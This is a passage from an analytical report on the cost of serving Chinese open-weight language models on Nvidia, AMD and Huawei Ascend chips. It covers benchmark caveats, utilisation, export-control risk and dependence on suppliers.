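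The speeds in these tables exclude the wait before the first token, which can be long. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to SGLang that raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's output by 141% but lengthened the median wait from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A user who waits 59 seconds and then receives 444 tokens at 50 per second gets about 6.5 tokens per second overall. They expect most real services for agents to keep the wait under five seconds for nine requests in ten, so a buyer should ask about the wait as well as the cost.

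### What four Chinese models cost

The table gives the cost per million total tokens on AgentX. All chips in a row ran the same model at the same speed per user, so their costs can be compared fairly. The GLM row's costs are not comparable with those in the other rows because it uses a much higher speed.

| Model | Date and speed per user | B200 | B300 | GB300 NVL72 | MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
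| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late September 2026, 50 | about $0.007 | $0.011 | $0.011 | $0.018 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Late September 2026, 50 | No result | $0.004 | $0.006 | $0.006 |
| Kimi K3 | Late September 2026, 50 | about $0.105 | $0.103 | $0.038 | $0.063 |
| GLM-5.3 | December 4, 2026, 125 | $0.033 | $0.036 | $0.012 | $0.036 |

The first three rows come from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. The two B200 figures are calculated from the percentages it gives for the other chips. The last row comes from SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for GLM-5.3*.

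The choice of model affects cost much more than the choice of chip. On a B300, Kimi K3 costs about 26 times as much per token as V4.1 Flash. Within any row, the most expensive chip costs at most about three times as much per token as the cheapest, and no chip is cheapest in every row. A buyer whose work can be done by a smaller model will usually save more by switching to it than by finding the best chip.

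The table has no TPU or Trainium column because SemiAnalysis gives no cost for either in these comparisons. The article list in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* advertises "up to 50%" better performance per dollar on Google's Ironwood TPU, but that is a best case, and a buyer needs the result for its own model and speed. InferenceX doesn't test Trainium, so Amazon's customers would have to run their own trial or compare the prices on Bedrock.

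Small differences in the table are not reliable. For V4 Pro on a GB300 rack, SemiAnalysis gave $0.006 at 55 tokens per second in August but $0.011 at 50 in late September. The hardware was the same, so the two figures probably come from different engines or settings. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, also from SemiAnalysis, gives $0.009 for the B300, while the table has $0.011.

A more serious problem affects setups that use separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers. SemiAnalysis warns that it calculates their cost per reading chip or per writing chip, not over all the chips, so the results are not strictly comparable with those for ordinary servers. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) gives a June result of $0.156 per million output tokens for V4 Pro on a GB300 rack, at 50 tokens per second on the 8K/1K workload. The rack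 processed about 11,200 tokens per second per chip, and one token in nine was output, so dividing the full hourly cost by the output alone gives about $0.52. The lower figure probably leaves out the chips that read the prompts, which the operator also has to pay for.

This way of counting tends to favour the big Nvidia racks, which use separate groups most often. A rack's lead of 10 or 20% over an ordinary server could disappear if SemiAnalysis counted every chip. The counting method is less likely to explain the rack's threefold lead on GLM-5.3, but a buyer about to spend millions on racks should still ask for a cost figure that covers the whole machine.

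### Why the ranking of chips reverses

AMD's chip costs less per hour than Nvidia's, so it can be slower and still be cheaper per token. At SemiAnalysis' rates an MI355X costs 65% as much as a chip in a GB300 rack. It wins on cost whenever it processes more than 65% as many tokens, and that share changes along the curve. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis compared the two on DeepSeek V4 Pro with the agent workload:

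| Speed per user | GB300, tokens per second per chip | MI355X, tokens per second per chip | MI355X as share of GB300 | GB300 cost | MI355X cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 67,911 | 36,512 | 54% | $0.009 | $0.011 |
| 124 | 20,420 | 16,609 | 81% | $0.031 | $0.025 |
| 170 | 8,828 | 5,434 | 62% | $0.073 | $0.077 |

Nvidia is cheaper at the low speed and slightly cheaper at the top speed, while AMD is cheaper in the middle. As with DeepSeek's R1, the rack's fast internal links help most at low speeds, when the rack serves hundreds of agents at once.

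These results are a big change from August, when the MI355X cost more than nine times as much as the GB300 at 76 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reported that month that the MI355X could not reach 200 tokens per second on V4 Pro with fixed-length requests, while a B300 could, at $1.41 per million tokens. On the agent workload, none of the chips SemiAnalysis tested could reach 200, including Nvidia's. It was fair in August to say that AMD could not serve V4 Pro at high speed. By October it could reach 170, so officials and buyers should give the date if they repeat the older finding.

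Kimi K3 needs more than one server of eight B200s but only one of eight MI355Xs, because the MI355X has more memory. For some weeks after the model's release, vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with the method that divides the model between servers, and Quilici and colleagues describe the B200's results in that period as "horrible". AMD's kernels failed on long conversations in the first week.

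The ranking can also depend on the engine. In August the MI355X was the most expensive of five chips for Kimi K3 with vLLM, at $0.26. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that with AMD's own engine, ATOM, the chip was cheaper than even the GB300 rack when a complete answer took 40 to 60 seconds. But hardly anyone uses ATOM to serve real customers. Quilici and colleagues know of one small advertising unit at Alibaba that does, and they attribute the low use to ATOM's missing features. A buyer can count on the ATOM result only if its engineers are willing to run that engine.

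More memory per chip helps with agents even when the model fits in less. Running V4 Pro, a B300 server held about 43 million tokens of text in fast memory, where it found 91% of the repeated input while serving 384 sessions. A B200 server had room for 22 million tokens and found 73% while serving only 196 sessions, so it fetched much of the rest from slower memory. The two chips still cost about the same per token because the B300 costs more per hour. A buyer serving short conversations would be paying for memory it doesn't use.

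The hourly price matters as much as any of these factors. In July, Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) found that the MI355X had 0.86 times the performance of the B200 on Kimi K2.6, though it did better with many simultaneous users. At SemiAnalysis' rates, the two chips would cost almost the same per token. Signal65 used average on-demand cloud prices of $4.71 for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200, presumably per hour, which makes the MI355X about 30% cheaper per token. Because the result depends so much on price, buyers should put their own quotes into the formula before looking at any ranking.

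Some countries are limited more by electricity than by money. At 124 tokens per second, AMD was cheaper on V4 Pro, but Nvidia's GB300 rack processed 21% more tokens per megawatt. At that speed, a government with plenty of money but a fixed power connection could reasonably choose the Nvidia rack, while one with ample power and a tight budget would choose AMD.

### How DeepSeek V4 improved after its release

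SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro from its release in April 2026 to day 43, in early June. For part of that time, SemiAnalysis's own GB300 rack was out of order, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent it two.

| Chip and engine | At first | Later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack, SGLang | 2,200 tokens per second per chip | 11,200 in June | 5 times |
| B300, SGLang | Not stated | Within a week | 3 times |
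| B200, vLLM | 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt | Nearly 500,000 on June 5 | 1.7 times |
| MI355X, SGLang | 20 tokens per second per chip | 2,256 on day 26 | Over 100 times |

The GB300 figures are from PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*. Like the B200 figures, they are for about 50 tokens per second per user. The AMD figures are for much lower speeds, 2.4 at first and 9.4 on day 26.

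Practically all of these gains came from software, because the chips stayed the same. On the GB300 rack, developers added speculative decoding and spread the model's experts over 16 chips instead of eight. The B300 gained from a new kernel that handles all the experts in one operation and from spreading them over four chips instead of eight. On the MI355X, AMD's engineers replaced slow general-purpose routines with kernels written for the chip and got the model's own four-bit format working.

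AMD's hundredfold gain by day 26 was so large mainly because performance on the first day was so poor. At first each user got one or two tokens per second, which Shan and colleagues call unusable, and ATOM could serve only one person at a time.

Nvidia's software had a fault that was worse in one respect, because users could not easily see it. A kernel in TensorRT-LLM worked only for models of a certain internal width, and V4 Pro was wider. At first, a check stopped the engine from running the model and displayed an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed that check without fixing the kernel, and for more than a week the engine ran the model but produced corrupted answers. That version would still have scored well on a test of speed alone. SemiAnalysis found the fault and wrote the fix.

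The improvements continued after day 43. The cost of Kimi K3 on the MI355X fell from $0.26 on August 21 to $0.063 in late September, and on the GB300 rack it fell from $0.080 to $0.038. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, from November, shows that running V4.1 Flash on the B300 at 100 tokens per second per user cost $0.001 per million tokens, 56% less than on October 2. GLM on the B200 became 53% cheaper over about the same time, but GLM on the MI355X became 7% more expensive.

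It seems sensible to ignore results more than about two months old, and to avoid choosing a chip in the weeks after a model's release. A buyer signing a three-year contract can expect its costs to fall, but it can't assume they will fall equally on every chip, because gains have tended to come faster on chips whose software was worst to begin with.

### What other benchmarks add

Artificial Analysis runs a test of agent workloads, AA-AgentPerf, that counts how many agents a system can serve at once. TechDefused's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 runs 20x more agents per megawatt in AgentPerf* reports that the GB300 rack came top in the first results, with up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Nvidia's older H200. InferenceX points in the same direction. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 had 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The two results use different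 measures and different chips, so they support little beyond the general point that older Nvidia chips are a poor choice for agents.

Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists the full launch command for each of 108 setups, so buyers can copy them. One setup, for V4.1 Flash on the new Vera Rubin rack, uses a version of vLLM with Nvidia's own patches. SemiAnalysis mostly tests the standard releases of vLLM and SGLang, which are closer to what an ordinary customer would install.

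MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the oldest of the well-known benchmarks. It has included a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, since September 2025. Chip makers and their partners submit systems they have tuned themselves under common rules, including rules on accuracy, so the results are a good guide to what a chip can do when experts set it up. A buyer can use MLPerf to check whether a chip's speed on InferenceX is plausible, but MLPerf doesn't publish cost per token, so the buyer needs an hourly price to calculate it.

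### From the cost of a full server to the price a buyer pays

Providers charge different prices for new input, cached input and output, so a fair comparison has to use the same mix of tokens as the benchmark. The typical AgentX request is a convenient one. Suppose that 95% of its 142,016 input tokens come from the cache, which is about what good systems achieve. *API Price Comparison Table* (2026) lists the prices on April 27, 2026:

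| | DeepSeek V4 Pro, from DeepSeek | GPT-5.5, from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $0.435 | $5.00 |
| Cached input, per million | $0.003625 | $0.50 |
| Output, per million | $0.87 | $30.00 |
| One typical AgentX request | $0.004 | $0.116 |
| Average per million total tokens | $0.028 | $0.82 |

DeepSeek's average price of $0.028 is about two and a half times the cost of running V4 Pro on a B300, and nearly four times the cost on a B200. That margin is believable for a company that also pays for idle chips, staff and research. The price was also discounted. V4 Pro's release prices, $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output according to AINews' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T-A49B and Flash 284B-A13B*, were exactly four times as high.

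At April prices, GPT-5.5 cost 29 times as much as V4 Pro for the same request, or nearly 60 times as much at OpenAI's higher price for long conversations. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released newer models. In July, DeepInfra's *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro vs GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that closed models cost five to thirty times as much per token as the three Chinese models. DeepInfra sells access to open models, so it has a reason to stress the difference, but the April prices support its figures. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses and how many attempts it needs, so the difference in price per token can overstate the savings.

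DeepInfra's average price for V4.1 Flash, about 7 cents per million tokens, is 17 times the September cost on a B300. Very little of the difference is probably profit, because ordinary customers reuse less text than AgentX's agents do and no provider's chips are busy all the time.

Idle time matters most to a buyer that runs its own server. The benchmark measures an hour of steady full load, but a rented chip costs the same when nobody is using it. If a server does a share *u* of the work it could do, the real cost per token is the benchmark's cost divided by *u*. An office that keeps its server fully busy for only 40 hours a week, and idle the rest of the time, has a *u* of 24%. Most offices would have a lower *u* because they also have quiet hours during the day. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* lists network delays, hardware failures and uneven workloads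 as other reasons real systems fall below theoretical estimates.

Take a ministry that rents eight MI355Xs to run Kimi K3 for its programmers. The table starts from the September cost of $0.063 and adjusts it for the hourly price and the share of capacity in use:

| Price per chip-hour | Fully busy | 25% busy | 5% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 (large cloud company that owns the chips) | $0.06 | $0.25 | $1.26 |
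| $2.10 (SemiAnalysis' retail rental price) | $0.09 | $0.35 | $1.76 |
| $4.71 (Signal65's on-demand price) | $0.20 | $0.79 | $3.96 |

The cost of the same model on the same chip rises more than sixtyfold from the top left to the bottom right, a far bigger difference than any between the chips.

At the on-demand price, the ministry pays about $330,000 a year for a server that could handle roughly 32,000 typical AgentX requests a day. If the programmers send 1,600 a day, the server is 5% busy and each request costs about 56 cents. At the April price, GPT-5.5 would have cost about 12 cents per request, so the ministry would be paying nearly five times as much to use the free Chinese model. It would break even with GPT-5.5 if the server were about 24% busy, the same share as for the office that keeps its server fully busy for a 40-hour week.

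A second server for reliability would double the cost per request again. But a ministry that commits to a server for several years should pay much less than the on-demand price, and it can fill the quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as translating archives or testing software. Several ministries could also share one service. This would help less than you'd expect from the number of users, because their busy hours would mostly coincide, but two ministries with half-empty servers could still replace them with one.

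A buyer with little traffic will nearly always spend less by paying an inference provider by the token, because the provider's customers are in different time zones and keep its chips busier. Even a large buyer may not save money by running its own server. A fully busy B200 at Signal65's on-demand price would process V4 Pro's tokens for about $0.033 per million, slightly more than DeepSeek's discounted price in April. The usual reason to run a private server is therefore to control the data and the exact version of the model. A government that wants this control should treat the extra cost as its price.

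## Comparing the same models on Chinese chips

A buyer outside China can now rent Huawei's newest AI chips, and DeepSeek's models evidently run well on them. Whether this would save money is much harder to tell, because almost all the published speeds come from Huawei or DeepSeek, and reports of Huawei's overseas launch don't include a price. Other Chinese companies design AI chips, but Huawei's Ascend line is the largest and the one available abroad.

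### The Ascend 950 and its linked systems

Shan and colleagues explain that Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The cheaper 950PR is meant for processing prompts and running recommender systems. The 950DT has faster memory, for generating answers and training models. Huawei planned to have the 950DT in its own cloud by August 2026, a few months early, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

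| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Four-bit operations per second (trillions) | 2,000 | 2,000 | No four-bit circuits | 13,500 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed (TB per second) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

The Ascend figures are Huawei's own, from the roadmap it presented in September 2025. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, notes that Huawei has published no datasheet accessible in the West.

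A Chinese research firm that TrendForce cites places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200. That is generous by Huawei's own figures, because it holds at best for four-bit models, which the H100 and H200 have to process at their eight-bit speed. In eight-bit work the 950PR is half as fast as either Nvidia chip, and its memory is a third as fast as the H200's. The 950DT's memory comes close to the H200's, but the B300 has twice as much memory, running twice as fast. Kimi K3 would need about twice as many 950DTs as B300s, since sixteen 950DTs hold 2,304 GB, the same as eight B300s.

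Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Nvidia grades only the processors. Two servers labelled "950DT" may therefore differ in speed, so a contract should name the exact variant.

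Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. The full Atlas 950 system has 8,192 chips, and Huawei rates it at 16 million trillion four-bit operations per second. Nvidia rates a GB300 rack of 72 chips at about 1.1 million trillion, so the Huawei system is rated about as fast as fifteen racks, or 1,080 Nvidia chips.

Headlines about these systems can mislead. 星島日報's *昇騰950算力是英偉達同級別6.7倍* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 system Huawei exhibited in July has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's equivalent. Jin's *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026) reports that the machine on show had 1,024 chips and compares it with Nvidia's NVL144 rack. The ratio makes sense only for the full version, which has 8,192 chips. That is 57 times the 144 processors in the Nvidia rack, so each Huawei chip would be about an eighth as powerful as each Nvidia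 one.

More chips also use more power. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's previous linked system, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 rack but used about four times the electricity. There is less data on the 950's power use. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested drew 203 watts with no program running, which doesn't show what a 950DT uses under load. A government with a fixed power connection would need that figure to compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's.

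### The CANN software

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It includes the kernels, the compilers and the programs that move data between chips, and Huawei began publishing its source code in August 2025. An Ascend chip has separate cores for multiplying matrices and for other calculations, and each kind runs its own code. It also has small general-purpose processors for planning the work and a dedicated unit for exchanging data with other chips. Engineers therefore usually have to rewrite CUDA kernels to run them on Ascend.

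Huawei has tried to reduce that work. Wccftech, a hardware news site, quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology companies were happier with the 950PR than with earlier chips because it is more compatible with CUDA. A buyer with its own CUDA kernels would still need to test how much of that code runs unchanged.

Huawei's software already supports DeepSeek's models well. When V4 came out in April 2026, Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN were the only two platforms that supported it properly on the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. When R1 came out in January 2025, only CUDA worked on the first day.

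DeepSeek does much of this work itself. On September 30 it released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on December 1 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence and also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A foreign buyer can therefore run V4.1 Flash with the same software DeepSeek uses. For Kimi K3 or Qwen, the buyer should ask Huawei for a working setup and run the accuracy tests that Moonshot and others publish.

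### What the speed figures are worth

Older evidence covers the Ascend 910C, the chip before the 950. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* gives a rough comparison of single chips. Huawei and the inference provider SiliconFlow then tested DeepSeek's R1 on 384 linked 910Cs in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). They used separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, and spread the model's experts across many chips. Each chip reading prompts processed 6,688 tokens per second. Each chip writing answers produced 1,943 tokens per second when each user received at least 20 per second, but 538 when each user received at least 67.

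The paper reports that this result beat published Nvidia results per unit of theoretical computing power. That measure favors chips with a low rated speed and leaves out price and electricity. The result does show that Huawei's links between chips were fast enough to spread a large model over hundreds of them. The 910C had no eight-bit floating-point (FP8) circuits, so the engineers had to convert R1 to another format. The 950 calculates directly in FP8 and in MXFP4, the format Kimi K3 uses.

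The best-known outside analysis of the 950DT does not report the chip's speed. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues examined a trace, a timeline of every operation, from DeepSeek V4 running on sixteen 950DTs. They call the model V4 Pro in a heading but V4 Flash, which is much smaller, in the text. The trace covers three steps of text generation and shows the chips exchanging data while they calculate, and the small on-chip processors scheduling later work while adding almost no time. This is good evidence that the software is well made, but it doesn't show that the chip is fast, because a slow chip can also be busy all the time.

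Huawei published its own speed figures for V4 on the day of release. It reports the time per step instead of per token, because speculative decoding can yield several tokens in one step. If a step took 20 milliseconds and the model accepted an average of 2.5 tokens per step, each user would get 125 tokens per second. Shan and colleagues praise this method because buyers can calculate the speed using the acceptance rate for their own work.

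Shan and Patel's October measurements are fully independent, but they didn't run a model on the 950PR they tested. They timed how long its cores waited for data. The wait was about 134 billionths of a second with up to 18 blocks of work and 391 with 64 blocks, which is more blocks than the chip's 56 vector cores can run at once. Engineers can use such figures to write faster kernels, but a buyer can't work out a cost per token from them. SemiAnalysis promised in June to test Ascend against the H200 and B200 in the same way. In August it named chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google as coming to its InferenceX benchmark, but no Ascend chips.

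DeepSeek's account from December 1 is the most useful so far, because it covers real customers. It describes two hours of live V4.1 Flash traffic on 950DTs. The fullest set of figures is in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese-language report:

| Measure | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Average input per request | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input from the cache | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 0.277 seconds |
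| Speed per user | 137.9 tokens per second |
| New input per reading chip, at full load | 26,030 tokens per second |
| The same, counting cached input | 929,600 tokens per second |

The last figure is the one above it divided by 2.8%, the share of input that was new. Each user gets 138 tokens per second. The report's headline wrongly gives this speed as the output of a whole chip, which normally serves many users.

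The figures are consistent with each other. An average request has about 2,760 new tokens, which one reading chip can process in 0.11 seconds, so a median wait of 0.28 seconds is believable. If V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, as V4 Flash does, processing 26,030 tokens per second requires about 680 trillion operations per second, not counting attention. That is two thirds of the chip's rated eight-bit speed, or a third of its four-bit speed, which is high but possible.

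They also reflect nearly ideal conditions. Without the cache, the same chip would need 3.8 seconds to read an average request. A company that summarizes separate documents reuses almost no text, so its waits would be closer to 3.8 seconds.

A direct comparison with Nvidia still isn't possible. InferenceX's November cost for V4.1 Flash implies that a B300 processes very roughly 600,000 tokens per second while giving each user 100 per second. Most of those tokens are cached, as they are in DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek's 929,600 is higher, but it covers only the chips that process prompts. The account omits how many more chips generate the answers and how much power all the chips use.

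Tech Buzz China modelled DeepSeek's Ascend fleet and estimated its throughput at 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. One GB300 rack reached 79 billion tokens a day in a test, so the fleet would equal 140 to 215 such racks. The test used shorter prompts and better-tuned software, so the comparison is a rough guide to the fleet's size and of little use for judging individual chips.

### What a 950DT would have to cost

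The best clue to the price is DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 950DTs for an estimated $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each (AsiaAI.FYI, *DeepSeek's Huawei Order*, 2026). Over four years of constant use, that comes to $0.46 an hour per chip, before servers, networks, buildings and electricity.

Rated speeds give a rough idea of what a 950DT hour is worth, with arithmetic speed as the measure for reading prompts and memory speed for writing answers. Suppose that both chips reach the same share of their rated speed and that a B300 costs $2.26 an hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate for a very large cloud company:

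| Work | 950DT's speed as a share of a B300's | Hourly price at which both cost the same per token |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts in eight-bit numbers | 22% | $0.50 |
| Reading prompts in four-bit numbers | 15% | $0.33 |
| Writing answers | 50% | $1.13 |

If expenses other than the chip double the 950DT's hourly cost to about $0.92, it would be somewhat cheaper than a B300 for generating text but nearly twice as expensive for processing prompts at eight-bit precision. DeepSeek may do better, with cached prompts and a large order. A foreign customer renting from Huawei would also pay Huawei's profit.

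The break-even price rises with what the buyer would otherwise pay for Nvidia chips. If the best offer for a B300 is $6 an hour, a 950DT is worth up to $1.33 an hour for eight-bit reading and $3 an hour for writing. Ascend could therefore make sense for a buyer that faces high prices for American chips, even if it doesn't for Amazon.

DeepSeek also calculates that each chip at full load generates ¥117.9 (about $18) in revenue an hour at the company's off-peak prices. This figure doesn't measure cost, so it shows only that serving V4.1 Flash on Ascend is probably profitable for DeepSeek.

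### What training on Ascend would show

The widely repeated claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, entirely on Ascend chips comes mostly from second-hand reports. GLM-5's technical report describes adapting the finished model to run on Ascend and other Chinese chips, which is inference rather than training. Z.ai did say that it trained GLM-Image, a smaller image model, entirely on Ascend chips.

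Z.ai could still have trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips. The model has about 40 billion active weights and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If older Ascend chips sustained 130 trillion operations per second each, 10,000 of them would need about two months. Z.ai also has a reason to use Chinese chips, because it has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025.

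Reliability would be the hardest part of the comparison. The engineer Yuchen Jin, quoted in Tom's Hardware, called long training runs a critical weakness of Chinese processors. Huawei now advertises that its Ascend 950 cloud service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. These figures are design targets, and a successful GLM-5 run on Ascend would be better evidence of reliability.

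Whether GLM-5 was trained on Ascend chips hardly matters to a buyer who only wants to run it, because the model runs on Nvidia's and AMD's chips either way. Officials would care more, because training on Ascend would mean that a Chinese laboratory could make a strong model without American chips.

### How many chips Huawei can supply

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the older 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and to raise total Ascend capacity to 1.6 million units, according to a report that TrendForce cites. The 1.6 million units may be pieces of silicon instead of finished chips, and each 910C contains two pieces. Even if they are all finished chips, DeepSeek's order alone would take a tenth of them.

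Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in producing Ascend chips. Earlier Ascend chips used memory from Korea and wafers mainly from TSMC, and US export controls now restrict both. The many weak grades that Shan and Patel found suggest that Huawei's Chinese suppliers still struggle with quality.

In April, DeepSeek warned that V4 would have limited capacity until Huawei shipped large 950PR systems in volume in the second half of the year, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. In September, Huawei announced that more than 1,000 of its 910C systems were in use, TechNode reports in *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

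Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips do less work per watt. Foreign buyers compete with Chinese laboratories for this small supply.

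### Offers outside China

Huawei started selling abroad anyway in November 2026. These are the main documented cases:

| Offer | Date | Location of the chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sovereign AI" project in Malaysia | 2025 | Malaysia | Announced, then retracted |
| 950DT cluster in Shantou | November 2026 | China | Running, for foreign customers |
| Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 clusters | November 30, 2026 | Not announced | On sale |
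| Huawei data centres in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia | November 2026 | Latin America | Planned |

The Shantou cluster exports tokens instead of chips. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes how it stands where China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore and processes foreign users' requests in China. It would therefore not help a ministry that chose a downloadable model to keep its data at home. The cluster cost ¥1 billion, or about $150 million, which would buy at most 9,400 chips at DeepSeek's reported price.

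Huawei's cloud service is closer to what a buyer needs. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers have been able to rent whole clusters since November 30, two months after Chinese customers could. Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, sees strong demand in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates, according to IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026). Neither article names a customer, so a buyer should ask Huawei for one to talk to, and ask which country the servers are in.

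Huawei's plans for Latin America have moved quickly. In June it was only considering Ascend chips for the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By November, TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026) listed four countries for data centres with the 950DT. Brazil is one of the five countries that the November rule added to the US licence requirement, so Huawei will probably find customers there that it would not have found a year ago.

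### The US warning about using Ascend

American export rules can apply to Huawei's chips too. On May 13, 2025, BIS issued guidance on advanced chips from companies headquartered in China, and named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS argued that Huawei probably designed these chips with American software, or had them made on equipment that depends on American technology. That required a US licence, which BIS said Huawei probably did not have. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may knowingly buy, use, finance, store or service an item involved in such a violation.

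BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US law, but soon replaced this with a warning about the risk of using them, which leaves more room for argument in a particular case. In the guidance, BIS advises companies to check with the supplier that the necessary licences exist. It also says it does not intend to punish anyone who obtains a chip only to analyse or test it.

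The 950 came out after the guidance, but the same reasoning probably covers it. By Huawei's figures it has a TPP of 8,000 (1,000 trillion operations times eight bits), well above the 4,800 at which US rules class a data-centre chip as advanced. Renting the chips may not avoid the problem, since the prohibition includes use. Some DeepSeek API customers may already be using Ascend without knowing it, because DeepSeek has served part of its API traffic on Huawei chips since V4 came out. The rule requires knowledge of a violation, so these customers are much safer than a company that signs a contract for an Ascend cluster.

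For a buyer in Jakarta or Abu Dhabi, losing access to American chips is a more practical risk than an American court case, which the buyer may doubt would be heard. BIS decides whether to license the buyer's chip imports and can blacklist companies. Complying with the American measure is also awkward, because China's commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that anyone who helps carry it out may be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries needs legal advice before it either rents Ascend chips or publicly refuses to.

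### Who could use Ascend today

Chinese chips aren't yet a real alternative for most foreign buyers. A company that can get American chips would take on legal risk and uncertain supply by switching, for savings that nobody has demonstrated. It would also have to pay to move its software to CANN.

For a buyer that can't get American chips at all, a rented 950DT cluster running V4.1 Flash could be a usable service now, provided Huawei has chips to spare. Russian companies are the obvious example, and some buyers in the five newly restricted countries may be in the same position if their licences take too long. A buyer that mainly wants a second supplier might wait for the 960DT, which ServerNews expects in early 2027 with 288 GB of memory, as much as a B300.

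The cost per million tokens on a 950DT rented outside China, measured by someone other than Huawei or DeepSeek, is the figure most likely to change the answer. Calculating it requires only an hourly price and a test on a familiar model, with every chip counted. If it matched the B300's cost, a buyer would have an economic reason to choose Ascend, and the main obstacles would become Huawei's limited output and the American warning.

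## Judging how dependent the buyer becomes on each supplier

A buyer that runs a Chinese model on American chips depends on the chip maker and on the laboratory that trained the model. Unless it owns its servers, it also depends on a cloud company or inference provider. The cost of leaving varies a lot between them. These are rough estimates for a model that the common serving engines already support:

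| Supplier | What the buyer redoes | Time | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or inference provider | Connection, access rules, accuracy tests | Days for token access, weeks for rented servers | Little, if the new provider installs the model correctly |
| Chip maker | Serving setup, accuracy tests, any kernels of its own | Days to weeks for software, months for delivery | Between nothing and most of the speed |
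| Model developer | Prompts, agent tools, fine-tuned versions, tests | Weeks to months | About 12 weeks of progress, if it moves to the best American open model |

### Leaving a cloud or inference provider

A customer that pays by the token can usually switch providers in a few days. Its engineers change the address, key and model name in their software and repeat the accuracy tests. Popular Chinese models have a dozen or more providers outside China, so the customer can nearly always find another.

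Leaving a provider takes longer if it holds more than a copy of the public weights, such as the buyer's fine-tuned version or the rules on which of the buyer's employees may see which documents. Before signing, a buyer should check that it can download its fine-tuned weights.

The provider also holds records of what its customers typed. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that were suing it. Ferrari points out that OpenAI could produce them because it stored them on its servers. An American provider serving Kimi could receive the same kind of order, so using an open-weight model protects the records only if the buyer also runs the servers.

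The US government could also force a buyer to change providers. Sharma wrote in September that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If it issued one, American providers might all drop those models at about the same time, so having a second American provider would not help. A buyer worried about this needs its own copy of the weights and a host outside the United States where it has already tested them.

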